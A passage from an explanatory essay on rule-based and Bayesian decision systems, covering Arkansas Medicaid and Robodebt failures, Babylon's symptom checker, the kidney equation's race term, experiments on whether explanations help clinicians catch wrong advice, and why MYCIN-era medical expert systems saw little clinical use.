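A lawsuit in Arkansas gave outsiders a way to find out what the state's Medicaid software was doing. Medicaid pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people at home, and nurses used to visit each person and judge how many hours of care they needed. In January 2016, the state began setting the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The method used about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments to place each person in a category with a set number of hours, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

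People noticed these cuts immediately, but they could not find out whether the formula was working as intended. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, told KHOZ, a local radio station, that about half of those eligible had lost care. His organisation sued the state in 2016. Lecher reports that the litigation revealed two errors. The company that installed the software had used a version of the formula that ignored problems with diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

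People sued over the bad outcomes, and the lawsuit led to an examination of the logic. No one could have found these errors from the published method alone, because the installed version was different. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes wrong rules in benefit systems mostly to mistakes and inattention, which fits both Arkansas and Colorado.

In May 2018, a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, not because of the formula's errors, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. If the state had followed the proper procedure, the formula could have stayed in use despite its errors. The state settled a later lawsuit over the cuts in 2023 and promised changes to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay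 $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler rule, and its main fault was in the policy rather than the code. The government wanted to find people whose benefits it had overpaid because they had understated their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

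Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported earning nothing while unemployed, but averaging made it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. Unless they could disprove this, often with payslips that were several years old, the government could demand repayment.

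People could see this problem without reading the code. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. Officials went ahead, and the scheme expanded in 2016. Recipients, welfare groups and journalists soon pointed out the false debts. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal's decisions at this level were private and settled only individual cases. An appeal could have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone, but the government did not appeal.

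The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. For years, critics had been able to explain exactly what was wrong, but the government kept using the rule until it faced a judgment whose effect it could not limit to one person.

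### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a London company, offered a smartphone app that asked people about their symptoms and advised them on what to do. It used a Bayesian network of diseases, symptoms and risk factors to make diagnoses. In June 2018, the company announced that its system had scored 81% on questions typical of the qualifying exam for British general practitioners, for which the average pass mark had been 72%. In an accompanying paper, Razzaki and colleagues reported that the system matched doctors at diagnosing written test cases and that its advice was, on average, slightly safer than theirs.

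Fraser, Coiera and Wong examined this evidence in *The Lancet* later that year. They objected that the study was small, lacked statistical tests, and had doctors enter the symptoms even though the app was meant for patients. They concluded that the study did not show convincingly that the app would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that the app might do much worse.

Outsiders could not use the network's structure to check these claims, because they could not examine the full model behind the app. David Watkins, a cancer specialist in the British health service, tested the app by entering symptoms and posted recordings of its answers online, at first under a pseudonym. In 2019, he entered the same symptoms of a possible heart attack for a man and a woman. The app raised the possibility of a heart attack for the man, but suggested a panic attack or depression for the woman.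 Watkins could show that the advice was dangerous, but not whether it came from a wrong probability, a missing connection or something outside the network.

In February 2020, Babylon publicly called Watkins a "troll". It said that he had run about 2,400 tests and raised concerns about fewer than 100 of them, and that its own doctors had found genuine errors in 20. An outsider had therefore found errors that the company accepted, though the figures don't measure the app's error rate, because Watkins was looking for failures rather than testing a typical range of patients. In December 2020, Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns, more than three years after he had begun raising them. The app had been on the market throughout, under rules that let its maker register it without an independent review.

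### The race term in the kidney equation

A dispute over kidney tests shows what critics can achieve when they can see the part they object to. The equation involved is a regression formula, which researchers fit to measurements from many people. Although it is not an expert system or a Bayesian network, it is relevant here because each of its terms is visible and has a stated meaning.

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by estimating how much blood they filter per minute. Measuring this directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, along with the patient's age and sex. An equation from 1999 and its 2009 replacement also included race. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The researchers included race because, in their data, Black participants had better kidney function on average than others with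 the same creatinine level.

In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, even if they are not yet on dialysis. If the equation gave 18 before the adjustment for race, a patient who was not Black qualified. A Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level got a result of 18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9 and had to wait until their kidneys deteriorated further.

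Critics could read the equation in medical journals without obtaining any code, and many laboratory reports printed separate results for "African American" patients and everyone else. Medical students and doctors objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biological differences, and that the race term could delay care. Some hospitals stopped using the term from 2017. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, listed the equation among many medical formulas that adjusted for race. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology then set up a task force, which in September 2021 recommended a new equation without race.

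People could see the race term in the 2009 equation, but they needed other evidence to decide what should replace it. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The 2009 equation had overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The task force therefore had to judge which errors were more acceptable, as well as whether race belonged in the calculation.

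In January 2023, the national transplant network told hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to correct their waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received credit for an average of about two more years of waiting, according to the organisation that runs the list. But the task force's recommendation came 22 years after the first equation with a race term was published.

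### Access, motive, skill and power

The kidney case suggests that readable structure leads to corrections when outsiders have access to it, a motive to examine it, the skill to judge it and the power to force a change. Robodebt's critics had access, motive and skill by 2017, but they lacked the power to stop the scheme until the Federal Court case. In Arkansas, litigation provided access to the formula and a way to block it. The *Denver Post* could publicise Colorado's cancer rule but could not make the state correct it.

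Babylon fits this explanation less well, because Watkins found dangerous answers using only the public app, medical knowledge and persistence. Access to the network would have mattered more for the next step, finding the cause of each answer and working out which other patients it might affect.

No outsider was needed in the hospital cases. The staff in Boston could read the thyroid rule, had good reason to want it to work, and corrected it within a day of finding the fault. But for over three years, nothing had drawn their attention to that rule among the 201 in use. Regular checks of alert counts and doctors' complaints would probably have helped more than opening the rules to the public. Hospitals could run the same checks on a neural network, since the checks require only its outputs. Repairing the network would be harder, because it would have no single line where staff could add code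 7099.

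## Did seeing the reasoning help users judge the advice?

The Boston doctors who complained about the beta blocker alert could tell it was wrong without seeing the rule behind it. MYCIN's designers hoped explanations would help in harder cases, where a doctor cannot tell from the advice alone whether to follow it.

### What physicians asked for

According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the MYCIN group's history, the group could not prove that explanations made a difference without controlled studies in a clinic, and MYCIN never reached routine use. Another chapter, *The Problem of Evaluation*, suggests comparing two versions of a system that differ only in the feature being tested. It also says that essentially no expert systems had yet been formally assessed for acceptability to their intended users.

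In 1980, the group asked physicians for their opinions instead. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports how 146 physicians rated 15 statements about what an advice system should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The highest average rating, 1.42, went to the statement that a system should be able to explain its decisions to physicians. Being available at any time and place came next, at 1.14. On average, the physicians disagreed that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45).

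That last rating does not mean that physicians would have given up accuracy for explanations, because they were not asked to choose between the two. They may have thought perfection was unrealistic. Teach and Shortliffe still concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

The sample was also unusual, since 85 of the 146 physicians had signed up for a Stanford course on artificial intelligence in medicine. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors, and most of their colleagues who received the same questionnaire did not return it. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, but they saw no reason to expect a national survey to give very different results.

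A larger sample would still have recorded only what physicians believed they wanted, and people can want explanations without making better decisions after reading them.

### More willing to follow advice

An explanation may make people more willing to follow advice, help them understand how a system works, or help them notice when the advice is wrong. Some writers on expert systems have counted greater willingness to follow advice as a success in itself. *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, a 2008 review by Darlington, lists greater adherence to a system's recommendations among the benefits of explanation.

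Suppose a system gives correct advice in 90 of 100 cases, and its users follow 70% of the correct advice and 70% of the wrong advice. They follow 63 correct recommendations and 7 wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates to 90%, they follow 81 correct recommendations and 9 wrong ones. The users probably do better overall, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad, and either of the two extra mistakes could be serious.

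In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether explanations made users more willing to accept an expert system's advice. Twenty practising auditors judged the output of a simulated expert system that offered three types of explanation. A trace showed the steps the system had taken, as MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands did. A justification gave the reasons for those steps, which Clancey had found missing from MYCIN's rules. A strategy explanation described the overall plan. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

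This result supports Clancey's view that users need more than a list of rules. However, Ye and Johnson measured changes in the auditors' beliefs, and an auditor can also become more convinced of a wrong conclusion. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are very important and hard to check. In such fields, users would also find it hardest to catch a convincing but false justification, like the discredited story that bacteria "eat" glucose.

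Darlington summarises research by Arnold and colleagues (2006), who found that experts were more likely than non-experts to consult explanations to resolve a disagreement with the system, while non-experts were more likely to use them for learning. If experts mainly consult explanations when they already disagree with the system, they may not read them when they have missed an error in its advice.

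### Explaining a correct diagnosis

In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper (1993) ran the kind of comparison the MYCIN group had suggested. They used ALARM, a Bayesian network of 37 nodes that interprets monitor readings from patients under anaesthesia. Their program INSITE explained ALARM's conclusions by showing which findings supported or conflicted with a diagnosis and which chains of arrows linked those findings to it.

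Six anaesthesia residents and seven final-year medical students each worked through ten cases. For each case, they wrote down possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered again. Each person saw INSITE's explanations for five cases and only ALARM's probabilities for the other five, which gave 65 before-and-after pairs of answers with explanations and 65 without.

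| Change or opinion after using the computer | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Planned more confident action | 19 | 31 | < 0.05 (both confidence rows) |
| Planned less confident action | 10 | 4 | |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple for the case | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |

Without explanations, people sometimes added a wrong diagnosis even though ALARM ranked the right one first in every case. Suermondt and Cooper suggested that explanations made surprising changes in probability understandable, and so more believable. With explanations, people also tended to be more critical of ALARM's model, perhaps because they could see how many possibilities it left out. Suermondt and Cooper called this difference statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

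Suermondt and Cooper's statistical tests treated the answers as independent, although each person gave ten pairs of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. A bigger limitation is that they chose only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, because they did not want to mislead anyone. Participants who moved towards ALARM's leading diagnosis therefore became more accurate. Suermondt and Cooper left open whether explanations would give users false confidence in a wrong conclusion or help them reject it.

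### A visible formula and a large mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did include wrong advice. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

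Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for almost every flat, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

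In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001) and said they were slightly more confident in the model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Following the model would have helped them on ordinary flats, where it was more accurate than its users.

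The last two flats were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $1.05 million for bathrooms alone. It did not account for how odd that combination was, and its prediction was much too high. People who saw the formula could have worked out why, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not see it (p = 0.003). For the other flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model.

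Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, dividing the prices by ten in case New York's property market had confused people. The results were much the same.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that certain flats were unusual, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the version published in 2021, the researchers still say only that information overload "seemingly" caused the problem.

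Asking for a first estimate and flagging unusual cases are both easy, and neither requires a readable model. When the researchers looked back at the first two experiments, they found that the people who saw the most of the model, with all eight features and their weights, were the worst at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices.

These participants were members of the public working quickly for a small fixed fee. An engineer who spends weeks studying a model may well do better, as the discovery of the asthma rule suggests. The experiments on flat prices therefore cast more doubt on readability as a safeguard in everyday use than on its value to people who check a model before it is used.

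### Wrong readings of heart traces

Doctors probably encounter rule-based advice most often on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For decades, programs have measured these recordings, applied criteria written by experts, and printed a suggested diagnosis on the page. Doctors usually don't see all the criteria behind the diagnosis, but they can check it against the recording.

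*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 2,298 ECGs that a program had labelled as atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent blood clots.

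Doctors might have made some of these mistakes without the program. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti tested the computer's influence by giving 30 residents ten ECGs, some with its reading and some without. Correct readings raised the share of findings the residents identified correctly from 53% to 68%. When the computer's reading was wrong, residents who saw it agreed with it 68% of the time, while those who didn't see it made the same mistake 35% of the time.

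Neither study compared ECGs that displayed the program's criteria with ECGs that did not, so the studies show how much doctors rely on the program's readings, not what an explanation would add. They also show that doctors can accept a wrong label even when the evidence against it is on the same page.

### Explanations of biased predictions

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan took up the question that Suermondt and Cooper had left open, using models that interpreted chest X-rays. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article for the university, that the study involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients. The participants had to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist,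 each participant considered nine cases, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 people to receive explanations with the models' predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone.

The explanation was a heatmap, an overlay on the X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. The clinicians' accuracy on their own was about 73%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and by 4.4 points when they saw those predictions with heatmaps.

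The researchers had also deliberately trained biased models. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. According to their 2023 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, biased predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

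Jabbour pointed out that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means before it can help. To detect the bias from a heatmap, a doctor had to notice the emphasis on bone, connect it with age, and suspect that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. A rule in MYCIN's style would have stated that a patient aged 80 or older probably has pneumonia, which a doctor could have rejected much more easily. The Michigan study did not test such a rule, but the formula for apartment prices was just as explicit, and seeing it did not help people catch its largest mistake.

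### Newer experiments

Most recent research is about explanations of opaque models, so it bears only indirectly on rules and Bayesian networks. Its results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a February 2026 review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained advice.

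When advice is mostly correct, people can perform better simply by following it more often, so tests with wrong advice are more informative. In two of the reviewed studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the system, as a useful explanation should. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, a 2025 experiment with members of the public, reports that when participants and the model had both been wrong, participants' judgements shifted to the right answer after they saw the explanation of the model's prediction. The researchers suggest that explanations can lead people to reconsider their own decisions. Heatmaps did not protect the clinicians in Michigan from wrong advice, but these results suggest that other explanations can sometimes expose an error.

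Many studies still measure users' trust, which is easier to measure than how well they judge the advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a May 2026 review, found that trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments. Only eight of its 51 studies had a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heatmap-like explanations raised this to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the predictions alone.

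*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, found a benefit but tested only correct advice, as the ALARM experiment had three decades earlier. Its researchers acknowledged that agreeing with wrong advice has different consequences and called for experiments on how people respond to different types of error.

Other researchers doubt that explanations are the best protection for patients. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of how clinicians differ in their responses to explanations, cites the argument that rigorously testing a model, where its developers built it and elsewhere, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. If testers checked results for patients over 80 separately, they could discover that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in that group, rather than relying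 on doctors to notice.

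## Why did accurate, explainable medical systems see so little use?

Most medical expert systems never came into use, so their explanations could not help doctors. MYCIN's advice compared well with that of infectious disease specialists, but no hospital ever used it routinely.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked had picked the cases from a county hospital's records. For each case, one prescription came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them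 or that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
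| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings above the best faculty member. It also used drugs sparingly without missing a treatable organism. The doctors who had treated the patients didn't miss one either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one.

The evaluators rejected about a third of MYCIN's prescriptions, partly because they disagreed with one another. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, so they marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

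Ten cases is a small number, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. The evaluators also saw only the prescriptions. Nobody in the study read one of MYCIN's explanations or treated a patient on its advice.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

The MYCIN team had planned from the start to test the system on hospital wards. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the team's written history, they never did, and they retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

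*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the reasons, most of which the MYCIN team called mundane. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer, and when the computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources, and a research computer would also have been too unreliable for use on a ward.

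The designers also doubted that doctors would seek the advice. They had evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices. The infectious disease experts Stanton Axline and Victor Yu were both leaving Stanford, and it was hard to find money to extend a knowledge base that was already large and competent. The computer scientists had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to address them in a new system. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's drug knowledge went out of date.

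The team's list of reasons includes neither legal liability, which later writers often cite, nor dissatisfaction with the explanations. But the team was predicting how doctors would react, since doctors on the wards never had a chance to accept or reject the program.

### ONCOCIN and the paper flow sheet

The group chose its next medical problem, chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, with these obstacles in mind. The system it built to advise on this treatment was ONCOCIN. Each trial had a written protocol, often 40 to 60 pages long, and a large centre might run 30 to 60 trials. No doctor could remember all the details, so the need for help was obvious. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981) explains that the protocols also supplied much of the knowledge the system needed. The team encoded Stanford's most complex protocol in only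 a month, though oncologists still had to supply rules for situations that the protocols left to the doctor's judgement.

ONCOCIN entered limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Its screen imitated the paper flow sheet on which doctors already recorded each visit. Filling in the screen took five to seven minutes and replaced the paper form. The program worked out doses and tests while the doctor entered the data, so its advice was usually ready when the doctor finished. The screen also showed a brief justification for each dose.

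Doctors complained when ONCOCIN interrupted them with extra questions. They also disliked having to justify small dose changes, which they might make just because a different pill size was more convenient for the patient. The team moved the questions later in the form and stopped asking about insignificant changes. At the doctors' request, it also made the program print a progress note for each visit, which saved them from dictating one. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that this immediately made the system more attractive. None of the changes the paper describes concerned ONCOCIN's own explanations.

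ONCOCIN's success was modest. At first the system was available only three mornings a week, and it covered few protocols and patients. A data manager was on hand whenever it ran, and the team found this role crucial. ONCOCIN shows that doctors would use an expert system that took over some of their paperwork, but it never became a standard tool in cancer clinics.

### General diagnosis

INTERNIST-1, the University of Pittsburgh's program for internal medicine, had a harder task because its user might not have even a rough idea of what was wrong with the patient. It stored a profile of possible findings for each of about 500 diseases, with grades for how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often the disease produced it.

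The program scored each candidate disease by adding points for findings the disease explained and subtracting points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease left unexplained. A finding earned 40 points if it almost always pointed to the disease and 80 if it proved the disease. The program settled on a diagnosis when that disease led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points. As with MYCIN's certainty factors, related evidence could count twice. For example, bilirubin in the blood and in the urine each earned full points, although the first usually leads to the second.

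In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. They reviewed 42 cases but could use only 19, because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each of the others. Those 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 identified 25 of them, the hospital's doctors 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for publication 35. The researchers concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use. Its most frequent fault was attributing findings to the wrong cause, and they called its handling of explanation shallow.

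INTERNIST-1 was also slow to use. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a case took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time, and that only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run one. The team came to see that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, and it gave up what Miller calls the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for an answer. INTERNIST-1's successor, QMR, ran on a personal computer and answered smaller questions within seconds or minutes, such as which diseases could explain a particular set of findings.

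Upkeep took a lot of work even without new software. A contributor typically worked full-time for two to four weeks, reading 50 to 250 articles, to write one disease profile. By 2010, building and maintaining the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years. Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by only 1–3% a year, whereas knowledge of the best treatments has a half-life of a few years. A program that advises on drugs, as MYCIN did, therefore needs revising much more often than one that only diagnoses.

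By 1994, doctors could buy several general diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases from real patients. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses a program listed were relevant, and each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses a group of experts considered reasonable. But each also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Kassirer (1994) titled an accompanying editorial *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis—the Grade: C*.

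A doctor using such a list has to pick out the few good suggestions. In 1999, Friedman and colleagues tested this ability by having 216 medical students, residents and faculty physicians use QMR or Iliad on written cases. The share of cases in which they listed the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4%. This gain amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis in 17 difficult cases, and the doctor has to enter the findings for all 17. *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) reports that 108 physicians using QMR did better on cases where it could supply better information. A doctor can't tell in advance which cases those are.

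### Bayesian networks in medicine

Bayesian networks avoided some of the faults in these scoring schemes, but few reached patients either. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) screened 3,810 papers and analysed 123 from 2012 to 2018. Only 5% showed that a network worked on data from a different time or place. Three tested in a small study whether a network might change doctors' decisions, and none tested a network's effect in longer-term use. The review found no evidence that any of the networks was in clinical use.

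Readers also could not check most of these networks. Of the papers, 47% omitted the full graph, 73% omitted the probability tables, and only seven gave a complete set of probabilities. Doctors therefore often could not examine and dispute an arrow or a probability the way Pathfinder's expert could.

Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021) looked for the causes in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, which covered 116 of these papers. They grouped the barriers into poor data, doctors' resistance to new technology, models that lacked clinical credibility, no demonstrated clinical impact, inadequate accuracy, and no evidence that a model worked elsewhere. However, the list includes only barriers that model builders mentioned in their papers, which they rarely did, so it can't show which obstacles mattered most to doctors.

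The reviewers also warned that they may have missed commercial systems that never appeared in journals, such as Babylon's symptom checker. Their review also began too late to include TREAT, a Bayesian network for choosing antibiotics. In 2006, Paul and colleagues reported a randomised trial of TREAT covering 2,326 patients with suspected bacterial infections in Israel, Germany and Italy, on wards with or without access to the system. Among patients whose infection the laboratory later identified, 73% on the TREAT wards had received a suitable first antibiotic, compared with 64% on the others. The trial gave stronger evidence than MYCIN had, because doctors used TREAT's advice on real patients, but it did not show that TREAT saved lives.

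Intellipath, the commercial version of Pathfinder, did reach practising doctors. *Pathfinder*, a slide from a talk at Stanford, reports that the system's developers extended it from lymph nodes to about 20 types of tissue. The product combined the diagnostic program with text and an atlas of images on videodisc. Another slide, *Commercial system*, says it also explained which of the user's decisions were right or wrong. *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology*, by Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues, describes learning and teaching as goals alongside diagnosis, so a pathologist could have reason to buy the product even without following its advice.

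Little evidence survives of what happened to Intellipath's network. *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (McLachlan, Dube and colleagues, 2020) found that the most recent Pathfinder patents do not mention Bayesian networks, which suggests that later versions may have dropped them. The published evaluations of Pathfinder found that its accuracy was close to its expert's, but they did not measure whether patients did better when their pathologist used it.

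### Programs that entered routine care

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) reviewed the field in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* and found few, if any, programs actively advising doctors. Rule-based systems had practical uses in only a few narrow areas, such as interpreting lung-function tests and electrophoresis, a laboratory method for separating proteins. In both, an instrument produces the measurements, and the program interprets only one kind of test.

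Programs that read electrocardiograms also need no typing by the doctor, and they became far more common, although they did not match the best human readers. In 1991, Willems and colleagues compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases. The median program was correct in 69.7% of cases and the median cardiologist in 76.3%. In 1997, Brailer and colleagues found that cardiologists who saw the computer's reading finished 28% faster. But the studies of misread heart rhythms showed that some doctors accept the program's mistakes.

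In laboratories, rules were more successful when they were used for internal work. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, told CAP Today that his laboratory had succeeded only with rules of this kind, and called expert systems "the little [inference] engine that couldn't."

A program at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City did much the same job as MYCIN, but doctors didn't have to type in the details of each case. It took the patient's test results, allergies and kidney function from the hospital's electronic record and suggested antibiotics and doses. In 1998, Evans and colleagues compared 545 intensive care patients treated in the program's first year with 1,136 treated in the two years before. Antibiotic treatment harmed 28 patients in the earlier period (2.5%) and 4 in the later one (0.7%). Orders for drugs that did not work against the patient's organism fell from 206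 to 12. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes on the ward may have contributed. The program was convenient to use because the hospital had spent many years building its electronic record, and MYCIN's team had nothing like it.

Drug alerts use simpler rules and are now common in hospitals. Bates and colleagues reported in 1998 that serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55% at Brigham and Women's Hospital after doctors began ordering drugs on a computer that checked for allergies, interactions and unusual doses. Preventable injuries fell by 17%, which could easily have been due to chance. Part of the benefit must have come from typed orders and menus of standard doses, which need no expert knowledge.

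A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Forcing them to comply has its own risks. Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in a group without the block. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed. The rule was medically sound and easy to understand, but like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, it needed exceptions.

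Decision support as a whole has changed what doctors do more than it has helped patients. Kwan and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, mostly of alerts and reminders, with more than a million patients. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 5.8 percentage points on average. In the 30 trials that also measured whether patients reached clinical targets, such as a healthy blood pressure, the share who did rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

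### Ventilators and labour wards

SmartCare, a program built into some hospital ventilators, adjusts the ventilator itself, following its rules, as well as giving advice. It began as an expert system that doctors and computer scientists developed at a hospital in Créteil, near Paris, to wean patients off ventilators. Every few minutes, it checks the patient's breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the amount of carbon dioxide breathed out. It gradually reduces the pressure that helps the patient inhale if all three are within set limits, and raises it again if the patient struggles. Once the patient has managed for a while with little help, it displays a message suggesting that staff consider taking the patient off the ventilator.

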